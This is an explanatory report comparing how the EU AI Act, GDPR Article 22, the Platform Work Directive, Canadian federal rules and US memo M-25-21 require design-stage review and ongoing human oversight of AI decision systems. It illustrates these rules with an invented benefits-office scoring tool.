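# Design-stage review and ongoing human oversight: what AI governance frameworks require of human operators

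## What review before release and oversight during use each consist of

Organisations use AI systems to help decide who receives a benefit or which patient a doctor sees first. The outputs are sometimes wrong, and an error can cost someone money or harm their health, so laws and standards on AI require people to check these systems both at the design stage and during use. Design-stage review is a check of a system and its documents before release or first use. Reviewers repeat it only after a trigger such as a major change to the software. In ongoing oversight, people monitor the system during use and can correct its outputs or stop it.

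Many writers use "human oversight" for both review before release and oversight during use. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, note that it can take place at design time, run time or inspection time. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, also counts checks before deployment as oversight. But its *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) ranks supervision during operation as potentially the most consequential kind, because a person can still step in before an output takes effect.

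In an invented example, a benefits office receives 400 claims a day, and staff act on an AI system's eligibility score for each one. The system gets 3% of the claims wrong, which is 12 a day, and nothing on the screen shows which ones. Before release, reviewers can find this error rate by running the system on old claims whose correct outcomes they know, but they cannot tell which future claims it will get wrong. An overseer who reads claims during use can catch some of the day's errors, but if she finds seven, she cannot tell from that alone whether the system made seven, 12 or 20.

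| | Design-stage review | Ongoing oversight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| When | Before release or first use, and again after a trigger | Throughout use, at or near the point of use (where and when someone acts on an output) |
| Who | Mainly the developer's staff, sometimes with outside assessors | People whom the organisation using the system assigns to the job |
| What they examine | The system as a whole: test results, data, documents | Outputs in real cases, singly or in aggregate |
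| What they can change | The design, the instructions, the decision to release | The output in front of them, and whether the system keeps running |
| What record they leave | Test reports and technical documentation | Logs of outputs, corrections and the reasons for them |

The most important practical difference is what each group can change. Reviewers can change how the system treats every future claim, but they won't see those claims. An overseer sees a claim as it comes in and can correct the outcome, but can rarely change the design. Their records differ too, since a test report gives an error rate on test data, while a log of overrides (decisions by an overseer to replace or set aside an output) shows what staff did with real claims.

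The two overlap a little. Baum and Laux (2026) point out in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the organisation using a system has its own cycle of setting it up, running it and inspecting it, within the longer period in which the developer keeps the system live. When the benefits office tightens a threshold after a month of complaints, it is doing design work on a system that the developer released long ago.

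### Provider, deployer, overseer and affected person

*Article 3* of the EU AI Act, published online by the European Commission, defines a provider as an organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is an organisation that uses a system under its own authority. The benefits office is a deployer, and if it built the scoring tool itself and put it into service under its own name, it would also be the provider.

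The overseer is the individual the deployer assigns to ongoing oversight. The affected person is the one the output concerns, here the claimant, who may not know that a system was involved in the decision.

Article 3(8) of the AI Act defines "operator" as a collective term for providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. Engineers have long used the word for the person at the screen, and the EDPS does too. According to *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025), the category exists so that common provisions can cover all these parties while their specific duties still differ. The list does not include a caseworker employed by the benefits office or the claimant, and RTR's *Actors*, an overview by the Austrian regulator, notes that "users" and "affected persons" are not actors in the Act's sense. A manager who reads "obligations of operators"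 as a list of tasks for caseworkers will therefore give employees duties that the law places on companies and public bodies.

### What a review before release leaves open

Designers test a system under the conditions they expect, but some cases fall outside them. The EDPS gives the example of a fatal crash in 2016, when a Tesla in Autopilot mode failed to detect a white truck crossing the road against a bright sky. In a welfare system, such cases might involve income records that conflict with what a claimant declared, or undocumented hardship. Ideally the system would detect these claims and pass them to a person. The EDPS warns against assuming that it will, since a system can register high uncertainty and still carry on if nobody built a handover mechanism. Reviewers can check that the mechanism exists, but they cannot list in advance every case that should trigger it.

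The data can also change. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, name model drift, a decline in a model's performance over time, as one way AI systems come to cause harm. If a large local employer closed, the benefits office might receive hundreds of claims of a kind rare in the training data, and daily errors could rise from 12 to 24 with no change to the software.

The way a system is used can also change after the review. The review covers the system's intended purpose, meaning the use that the provider describes in its documents and sales materials. If the office starts using the eligibility scores to pick claimants for fraud investigations, it will be relying on scores that nobody has tested for that use.

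Under the AI Act, a "substantial modification" triggers a new review. This is a change to the system that the provider did not plan for in the initial conformity assessment (the procedure for showing that the system meets the Act's requirements) and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. On that wording, a new population of claimants would not trigger a review, because the system itself has not changed. The Act separately defines post-market monitoring, in which the provider collects and reviews experience from use. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and the overseer is usually best placed to do so.

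Staff reactions to the scores are the hardest thing to foresee. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) explain that reliable systems make this worse because it is rational for people to turn their attention to other tasks. If nothing bad follows for a while, they may slip into what psychologists call "learned carelessness". A caseworker who approves every score unread is right 388 times out of 400, so her daily experience will do very little to correct her.

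Durham Constabulary, an English police force, introduced a tool in 2017 that sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final decision on custody or rehabilitation, but according to the EDPS they frequently followed the tool. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from observers' reports, nobody ran a comparison, and officers may sometimes have agreed with the tool because it was right. Still, the EDPS sensibly concludes from such cases that where staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the deployer should treat the system as if it were deciding alone and organise oversight to match.

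Experiments can give reviewers some idea of the size of automation bias, but much of it depends on workload, management and screen layout in a particular office. Article 14 of the AI Act obliges providers to enable overseers to stay aware of this bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that this focus on providers does too little about design and context as causes.

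### What oversight cannot repair

In 2020 the exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise GCSE and A-level grades based on each school's past performance. About 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students fared worst. Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was applied. The EDPS rightly presents the case as a failure of authority. A power to correct individual grades would not have fixed the scheme either, because the fault lay in tying students' results to their school's record, which affected the whole set of grades.

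In the benefits office example, a system that got 30% of claims wrong instead of 3% would produce 120 wrong scores a day. Overseers who caught half of them would miss 60, compared with six at the 3% error rate, and would spend much of the day redoing the system's work.

The European Commission's early policy paper *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains the principle that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. Critics cited by Sterz and colleagues fear that systems will be tested less because someone will be watching them, and that oversight will serve to legitimise imperfect systems. Gaube and colleagues add that badly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

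### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The 2019 paper also defines three phrases used throughout the field. A human in the loop intervenes in every decision cycle of the system. The Commission thought this was neither possible nor desirable in many cases. A human on the loop can intervene during the system's design and monitors its operation. A human in command oversees the system's overall activity, including its wider social and legal effects, and decides when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all. For example, a caseworker is in the loop if no claim can proceed until she approves it, and on the loop if payments go out by default but she can halt one. A director is in command if she decides that claims from recently bereaved people will bypass the system.

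Baum and Laux define the first two phrases more precisely, by the person's role in causing the decision. They call a human in the loop a "gate", without which the process yields no decision, and a human on the loop a "switch", who can redirect a process that otherwise runs without her. One can tell the two roles apart by checking what happens if the person does nothing, since she is a gate if the claim waits.

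A gate, someone who must approve every decision, is causally necessary but provides no oversight if they click "approve" without judgement. Baum and Laux use this point to contrast two EU rules. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing", seems from its wording to require a human in the chain, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires effective oversight. They conclude that a well-prepared switch can protect people better than a perfunctory gate.

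It also matters whether oversight happens before or after a decision takes effect, regardless of how much time has passed since the system made it. An overseer who reviews the day's claims in one batch before the decision letters are sent can still change any of those decisions, and Baum and Laux class this with live monitoring. A weekly audit of letters already sent can change only how the system handles later claims.

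### What an overseer needs

Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and they identify four conditions a person must meet to do so.

The first condition is causal power, the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot might need a stop button, while for a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking and report problems to the provider. A stop button that does not work is a "pseudo-option" and gives no causal power. The second condition is epistemic access, which means the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and identify which action would reduce it. In the benefits office, the overseer would need to see the claimant's file as well as the score.

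The third condition is self-control, meaning that she can decide on an action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines it, as does work so dull that a normal person's mind wanders. The fourth is fitting intentions, meaning that she wants to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a hiring manager who must both pick the best candidates and guard against unfairness. These duties conflict if the only remedy for unfairness is to interview people who look weaker on paper.

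On their account, the first three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. They caution against carrying this over into law, which defines responsibility differently. Still, a caseworker with no working override, or no time to open the file, lacks something that responsibility requires, and a manager who blames her for the 12 wrong claims is blaming the wrong person. The conditions are deliberately vague because how much knowledge is "sufficient" depends on the setting, so they are more useful for finding what is missing than for proving that oversight is good enough.

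Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, doubted that people could do this job when it consists mostly of watching. Writing about process plants and flight decks, she cited research showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Skills also fade without use, so the person who takes over in an emergency is out of practice. Companies install automatic control because it does the job better than a person. Bainbridge called monitoring it an impossible task, since the person cannot check its decisions in real time and can judge only whether they seem acceptable.

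Some of Bainbridge's argument fits office work poorly. A caseworker reads files instead of watching dials, and 12 errors in 400 are much more frequent than the rare abnormalities she wrote about. But checking everything has its own problems. Faas and colleagues ran workshops in which small groups had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating.

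### Three layers of oversight

No single overseer is likely to do all the work of oversight, which Gaube and colleagues divide into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, people correct or stop individual outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist fixes an error in an AI-generated report on one patient. In systemic oversight, people look at many cases together and change the system, the task or the organisation around it. Gaube and colleagues give the example of a system designer who watches for drift and eventually retrains the model. Compliance oversight means enforcing legal and contractual obligations. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might order retraining based on patient reports.

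The layers are roles, and one person can hold several. A radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool also oversees it when she overrides its output and reports a pattern of errors. Baum and Laux see a danger in this overlap because someone who runs a process loses some of the distance needed to judge it. To compensate, they suggest placing an independent overseer at the systemic or compliance layer.

In the benefits office, the caseworkers are the real-time layer. Suppose eight of the 12 wrong scores each day concern self-employed claimants. Each caseworker sees only one or two of these, corrects them and forgets them. An analyst who collects a month of overrides can see the pattern and report it to the provider, if the caseworkers recorded what they changed and why. If the provider does nothing, the office's compliance officer can insist on a correction or press the office to stop scoring self-employed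 claimants.

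## Which duties apply in the European Union

As of December 2026, the benefits office's most detailed duties have not started. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, and Article 26 requires deployers to assign people to oversee them. Both articles apply to benefits systems from 2 December 2027, or later if the system is already running by then. Until then, the office mainly has to follow Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, and a general duty to support its staff's understanding of AI.

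### Which systems count as high-risk

A system can count as high-risk either because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment under the EU product laws in Annex I of the Act, or because it serves one of the uses in Annex III. The European Commission's online overview, *AI Act*, includes CV-sorting, exam scoring and credit scoring among its examples of these uses. Annex III also covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for benefits, so it covers the office's scoring tool.

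Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, human involvement does not take a system out of the high-risk class. A system that only advises a caseworker can still be high-risk, even if she takes every decision. The Act's wording supports this. Article 14 mentions automation bias "in particular" for high-risk systems that supply recommendations for human decisions, which would make no sense if such systems fell outside the class. Exempting a system because a person oversees it would also be circular, since appointing an overseer would remove the duty to have one.

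Article 6(3) exempts Annex III systems that pose no significant risk because their role is minor, such as performing a narrow procedural task, but it never exempts systems that profile individuals. A tool that sorts incoming post by type of claim might qualify, but one that scores claimants almost certainly would not.

The Commission notes that the guidelines are not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, the consultation ended on 23 July 2026 and the target for the final version was the end of 2026. In early December, neither that version nor the separate guidelines on providers' and deployers' obligations announced in the draft appeared to have been published.

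### Article 14: building a system that people can oversee

Article 14(1) of the AI Act, in the European Commission's online edition, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively for as long as they are in use, and to include suitable interface tools. Article 16 makes the provider responsible for meeting this requirement. Before release, the provider therefore has to work out how people in another organisation will supervise the system, possibly years later.

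Under paragraph 2, human oversight must aim to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. These include risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as from the system's intended use. If a provider could have foreseen that offices would use eligibility scores to pick claimants for fraud investigations, it should have designed the oversight with that use in mind.

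Under paragraph 3, oversight measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, such as a screen that blocks a refusal until the caseworker has opened the file. The provider can also identify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a second check on a sample of refusals. The Act allows "either one or both", so a provider can leave much of the work to the deployer.

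Paragraph 4 lists what the overseer must be able to do:

- understand the system's capacities and limits well enough to monitor it and spot anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system in a safe state.

The provider only has to enable these things, "as appropriate and proportionate", so a working override button will satisfy the fourth item even if no caseworker ever presses it. Of the four conditions of Sterz and colleagues, the list deals with causal power and epistemic access but does little for self-control or fitting intentions, which depend on how the deployer treats its staff.

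Paragraph 5 requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as a face match, before the deployer acts on it. This is the only staffing number in either article. Under Recital 73, reproduced by the German data protection firm DATUREX, the two people may come from different organisations, and automatic log entries are a sufficient record of their checks. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

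The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation that amended the Act in July, lets the Commission limit several of the Act's requirements, including Article 14, for products where product law already gives equivalent protection. The Commission must specify those cases by 2 August 2027. The text of Article 14 is unchanged, and the Commission cannot use this power to limit Article 26.

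Machinery is now on a list of products to which very little of the AI Act applies directly. The Commission must add requirements reflecting Article 14 to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028, but the rules do not have to reflect Article 26. On that wording, a factory that runs an AI-controlled machine would have no duty under the AI Act to assign a competent person to oversee it, although ordinary workplace safety law would still apply.

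### Article 26: assigning people to do it

Article 26(1) of the Act (European Commission online edition) requires deployers to take technical and organisational measures to ensure they use the system according to its instructions. Article 26(2) requires them to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", but the Act does not define these four terms.

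Paragraph 3 preserves "the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it carries out the oversight measures that the provider has indicated. The office must carry out those measures, but it can choose how. It can use its own caseworkers or a separate team, and have them work in shifts or in daily batches.

Neither paragraph specifies hours, a ratio of overseers to cases, a qualification or a budget. One overseer reviewing 400 claims in a seven-hour day has 63 seconds for each, while five overseers sharing the same claims have a little over five minutes. The first arrangement looks hard to defend as "necessary support", but the Act sets no numerical limit that rules it out. The EDPS sensibly recommends that organisations give reviewers sufficient time and stable, healthy and fair working conditions, but deployers are not legally required to follow this recommendation.

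The provider's instructions can fill part of this gap. If they require a person to open the file before every refusal, paragraph 1 makes that binding on the office, which must find the staff time for it. If they only recommend "appropriate human review", the office still has only the four undefined words to guide it. Providers have a commercial reason to require little oversight, because demanding instructions make their product look expensive to run. A buyer can estimate the cost of oversight by reading the instructions before signing.

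Under paragraph 4, a deployer must ensure that input data are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, to the extent that it controls the data. An office that feeds the system outdated income records would not meet this requirement, however good its overseers are.

Paragraph 5 requires the deployer to monitor the system on the basis of the instructions. If the deployer has reason to think using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority (the national regulator) without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must immediately inform the provider first, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If the benefits office's errors on self-employed claimants are serious enough to threaten their rights, the office must stop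 using the system, so someone there needs the power to switch it off at short notice. Banks and other financial institutions meet the monitoring duty by following the internal governance rules in financial services law.

Under paragraph 6, the deployer must keep any automatically generated system logs under its control for at least six months. It does not require anyone to record why a caseworker overrode a score, so an office that wants to learn from its overrides will have to collect those reasons on its own initiative.

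### Who answers for automation bias

The Act names automation bias only in Article 14. Laux and Ruschemeier object that this neglects design and context as causes. They also see difficulties in enforcing a duty about awareness, and they question whether the Act should regulate the risk of automation bias directly. In the benefits office, for example, the provider could put a warning about over-reliance on every screen. The caseworker could read it, believe it and be fully aware of the bias, but still approve the score because she has only 63 seconds for the claim.

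A defender of the Act can answer the point about design fairly well, because awareness is one item on a longer list and paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee the system effectively. A screen that shows a large green "approve" button and hides the claimant's file could breach that paragraph even if it includes a warning.

On context, the defender can argue that it would be odd to hold a provider responsible for its customers' caseloads when it cannot see them. The deployer can see them, and Article 26 makes it responsible for overseers' competence, training, authority and support. This answer is weaker because Article 26 does not mention automation bias, and its third paragraph protects the deployer's freedom over its resources, which the caseworker needs more of. Whether anyone has broken the law in her case depends on how a regulator interprets "support".

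Laux and Ruschemeier propose that harmonised standards, the technical standards a provider can follow to gain a presumption of compliance, should refer to the state of research on automation bias. A draft European standard on human oversight could include such a reference. So could the guidelines on Article 26 that the European Parliament and Council, in the Omnibus, required the Commission to issue. They told the Commission to pay particular attention to local public authorities, among others. They set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on overlaps with product law, but none for those on Article 26.

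### Penalties

Under Article 99(4) of the Act, a deployer that breaches Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to a provider whose system does not meet Article 14. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million.

For smaller firms, the maximum fine is the fixed amount or the percentage of turnover, whichever is lower. The Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million therefore risks a fine of at most €3 million (3% of turnover) instead of €15 million.

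Each member state decides how far its authorities can fine public bodies. In some countries a benefits office may face no fine, so pressure to comply would have to come from courts, auditors or the regulator's power to order corrections.

A regulator will find it easy to prove a breach if an office has assigned nobody to oversight or has given its caseworkers no way to override a score. Proving a breach will be harder if the office has appointed trained people but given them too little time, because the regulator must first persuade a court that the Act requires more.

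### When the AI Act's duties start

The Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force three days after its publication on 24 July 2026, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reports in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). It postponed duties that were due to start on 2 August. In the recitals, the European Parliament and Council attribute the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities, which had made compliance more burdensome than expected.

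| High-risk systems | Original start of Articles 14 and 26 | New start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Annex III uses, such as hiring or benefits | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products and their safety components | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Act will apply to systems already on the market or in service on the new dates only if their design changes significantly afterwards. An employer whose CV-sorting tool was in service before December 2027 could keep using the same design for years without having any duties under Article 26. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design stays the same. The AI Act would therefore allow the benefits office to run its present system for more than three and a half years without the kind of overseer Article 26 describes.

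Some parts of the Act already apply to deployers. The Act has banned eight practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition at work, since February 2025. A ninth ban, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, took effect on 2 December 2026. Transparency duties, such as those on deepfakes, have applied since August 2026. The AI literacy duty is the closest to oversight.

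### AI literacy before and after the Omnibus

Article 4 applies to providers and deployers of all AI systems, high-risk or not. Until July 2026 they had to "take measures to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff and others who operate AI systems on their behalf. The version that the European Parliament and Council adopted instead requires them to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" among the same people, and adds that they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

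The old wording required an organisation to do its best to reach a result, while the new wording only requires it to take suitable steps. If the benefits office gives its caseworkers an hour's webinar and half of them still cannot explain what an eligibility score means, a regulator could once have asked whether they knew enough and whether the office had done its best. Now the office can cite the webinar as the step it took. It must still take account of the staff's experience, the context of use and the people affected, so a webinar about chatbots would be weak evidence of compliance for caseworkers who handle eligibility scores.

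The recitals justify the change by citing the burden on smaller companies and feedback that strict obligations do not suit every organisation. *EU AI Act* (2026), a post by the German learning platform AI Campus, welcomes the new version as pragmatic and stresses that the measures remain mandatory. Article 99(4) sets maximum fines for a list of breaches that does not include Article 4, so national law largely determines the penalty. However, the Commission's AI Office can fine the operators it supervises directly for breaching any applicable provision of the Act.

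The Omnibus did not weaken Article 26(2). Once that paragraph applies, overseers must have the "necessary" training, and a deployer cannot cite the new Article 4 to justify having an untrained overseer. Until then, Article 4 contains the only training duty that the AI Act imposes on most deployers.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing", including profiling, if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refusal of benefits clearly has such an effect.

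Article 22(2) allows such decisions in three situations: when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, and when the person has given explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the decision, that law must contain suitable safeguards. A benefits claimant's rights may therefore depend on what the national parliament wrote into the benefits statute. The maximum fine for breaching Article 22 is €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. This is more than the maximum for breaching Article 26 of the AI Act.

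If a caseworker really takes the decision, it is no longer solely automated and the claimant loses the protection of Article 22 of the GDPR, but the system remains high-risk under the AI Act. Until Article 26 of the AI Act applies, an office has some incentive to involve a person mainly for appearance, since it could then claim to be outside Article 22 and would have no duties yet under Article 26. Courts have begun to rule on how much a person must contribute for a decision to fall outside Article 22. The law firm DLA Piper warns that in high-volume settings, a tool meant to support decisions can quietly start making them.

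Article 22 also sets no requirements for the competence, training or workload of the person who intervenes. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues more broadly for continuous and rigorous assessment of whether human control works. It concludes that without such assessment, oversight may fail to protect people and could even make their situation worse. Neither Article 22 nor Article 26 expressly requires a deployer to test its overseers in this way.

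### Article 10 of the Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive (European Parliament and Council, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831*, 2024) sets a more demanding oversight rule for automated management at companies such as Uber and Deliveroo. These companies use algorithms to hire workers, assign tasks, set pay and fire people, and about 43 million people in the EU work through such apps (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026).

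Article 10 of the directive requires platforms to oversee the effects of individual decisions that automated systems take or support, and to involve workers' representatives in evaluating those effects at least every two years. Platforms must have "sufficient human resources" for this work. The overseers need the competence, training and authority to do it, "including for overriding automated decisions" (quoted in the National Law Review). If they find that decisions have infringed workers' rights, the platform must take the necessary steps to prevent a repeat, which can mean changing or abandoning the system. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account.

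The article also protects overseers from dismissal, disciplinary measures and other adverse treatment for doing their job. Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act contain no such protection. An overseer who overrides many decisions slows the work down and costs her employer money, so without protection she may hesitate to use her authority for fear of a bad appraisal or losing her job.

Neither the Platform Work Directive's "sufficient human resources" nor the AI Act's "necessary support" sets a number of staff. But the directive makes staffing a separate legal requirement, so a regulator can ask a platform directly how many people it has for the volume of decisions it takes. Under the AI Act, the regulator would have to argue that "support" includes staffing. The directive's weakness is that it covers only digital labour platforms, so it would not help a caseworker at a benefits office.

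The directive is also law in very few places so far. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law, and a directive does not impose duties on private companies until they do. *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026) lists Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia as the only four that met the deadline. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it, and about ten other states had finished consultations or published work plans. On the day of the deadline, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Unions fear that some governments will use the occasion to weaken existing labour law (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, 2026). So in most of the EU, an overseer at a delivery platform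 cannot yet rely on Article 10 against her employer, and any protection she has comes from ordinary employment law.

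## Which duties apply under other national rules and voluntary standards

Outside the European Union, most binding rules on AI oversight cover only one group of organisations, such as federal departments in Canada or private businesses in California, so two benefits offices using the same scoring tool can have very different duties. Anyone setting up oversight needs to know whether each set of rules requires a review before use, a named overseer, training, time or money for the work, and proof that the oversight works. Most of the rules below require some kind of review, and several require training. None sets a minimum time per case or expressly requires an organisation to test whether its overseers catch errors.

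### Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* binds federal departments, but not provinces, cities or companies. It covers systems that make administrative decisions about clients, or assessments related to those decisions, even if the system only assists a caseworker.

A department must first complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, an online questionnaire that places the system at one of four levels, from I (little or no impact) to IV (very high impact). The level determines most of the department's other duties. The April 2023 version of the directive set them as follows:

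| | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Peer review before launch | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
| Final decision | System may decide | System may decide | A person | A person |
| Staff training | None | Documentation only | Documentation and completed courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with a check on completion |
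| Approval to operate | None | None | Head of the department | Treasury Board |

The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes made senior officials more accountable and improved testing and monitoring. *SCITUS* (2026), a paper on adapting a US risk framework to Canada, gives 24 June 2026 as the deadline for existing systems to comply. The rule on final decisions still seems to apply. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), published in November, describes it as mandatory at the two highest levels, but cites the 2023 wording.

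In Baum and Laux's terms, that rule requires a gate. A caseworker could satisfy the 2023 wording by clicking "approve" 400 times a day. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), which preceded the amendment, went further, proposing that at levels III and IV people review the system's output "for accuracy and appropriateness" and be able to override it. Training would start at level I and cover every employee who develops, uses, manages or makes decisions about a system, but level IV would no longer include a check that employees had completed it.

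The same proposals would require departments to document human overrides, complaints and unexpected impacts, and to use these records to find and correct problems. Article 26 of the EU AI Act contains no such duty. The adopted wording may differ from the proposals, so a department should check the current text before designing its logs.

### How the Canadian score decides whether a person is needed

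The boundary between levels II and III determines whether a person must make the final decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* sets the level using 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 75. A system reaches level III when its score passes 50% of the risk points. But if the department earns at least 80% of the mitigation points (60 of the 75), the tool deducts 15% from the system's risk score.

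Suppose a Canadian benefits office's system scores 90 risk points, or 53% of the maximum. That puts it at level III, where a caseworker must decide every claim. If the office also earns 60 mitigation points, the score falls to 76.5, or 45%, and the system drops to level II, where it can decide claims by itself. Some credit for good safeguards is reasonable, but the office can earn most of this credit through consultations, data checks and privacy protection, and then no longer needs a person to decide individual claims.

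The instructions also call for departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know the answer to a question. On a risk question, this means an unknown risk is scored as low. Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, reviewers first check the answers against the available information, which should expose such mistakes. However, a system gets no peer review if these mistakes place it at level I.

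Under the guide, departments should allow enough time for the review, for example one to three months, and ensure that funding is available. Reviewers normally need at least five years of relevant experience. They receive a description of where people will intervene and of the training employees get, so they can judge the planned oversight as well as the software. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. It can reject a recommendation if it gives a reason.

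A Canadian department must pay for the reviewer, but neither the 2023 directive nor the 2024 proposals require it to budget for the hours caseworkers will spend checking claims. Over several years, those hours will probably cost far more than the reviewer.

### M-25-21: minimum practices for US federal agencies

US federal agencies follow *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memorandum from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) usually called M-25-21. It replaced a memo from the Biden administration. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler and Selbst (2026) trace both memos to the same decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academia. Both required agencies to have minimum practices in place before using certain AI systems.

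The current memo attaches these practices to "high-impact" AI. This is AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's rights, health or access to government services. OMB presumes that certain uses are high-impact, and deciding eligibility for benefits is one of them. For such uses, an agency must:

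- test the system before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results
- complete an impact assessment, with comments from a reviewer inside the agency who did not help develop the system and a signature from the person accepting the risk
- monitor the system during use, with periodic human review where feasible
- provide "sufficient and periodic training, assessment, and oversight for operators"
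- ensure human oversight suited to the use, with a fail-safe where practicable
- give affected people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate.

It must also let users and the public submit feedback where appropriate.

"Operators" here are the people who work with the system, whereas in the EU AI Act they are mainly companies and public bodies. The training must be specific to the system and how the agency uses it, so a general course on AI would not be enough. The duty to assess operators comes closer than anything in the AI Act to requiring proof that overseers can do the job. But OMB does not define the assessment, so an agency could just give caseworkers a short quiz on the software, which would reveal little about their oversight. It would learn much more by giving them old claims with known errors and counting how many they find.

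The memo requires a signature from whoever accepts the risk, but it does not require a named overseer for each system. It also does not set hours or a budget for oversight. The impact assessment must summarize direct costs and any expected savings, and a careful agency could include overseers' pay there. Omitting that pay could make the same system look considerably cheaper.

M-25-21 binds agencies but creates no rights for the public, so a claimant whose caseworker had no training would have to challenge the decision under another law.

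### How an agency can avoid the minimum practices

An agency can avoid the minimum practices if the output is not "a principal basis" for the decision. OMB states that AI can be high-impact whether or not a person oversees the decision, so a caseworker's presence alone does not determine whether the practices apply. The caseworker's actual influence does matter, and an agency could argue that its staff treat the eligibility score as one minor factor among many. An official would have to submit that argument in writing to the agency's chief AI officer, who can revisit the classification at any time.

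The US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal hiring policy, has interpreted this exception broadly. Alder (2026), in *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*, reports that OPM advises agencies that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants is probably not high-impact. However, OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses includes pre-employment screening. The two positions are compatible only if recruiters form their own judgement. If they nearly always follow the system, its output is in practice the principal basis for the decision. An agency could check this by comparing recruiters' decisions with the system's recommendations, ideally including some decisions made before the recruiters saw the recommendations.

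Pilots are also exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them. The agency must still apply the minimum practices where practicable and let people opt out when possible.

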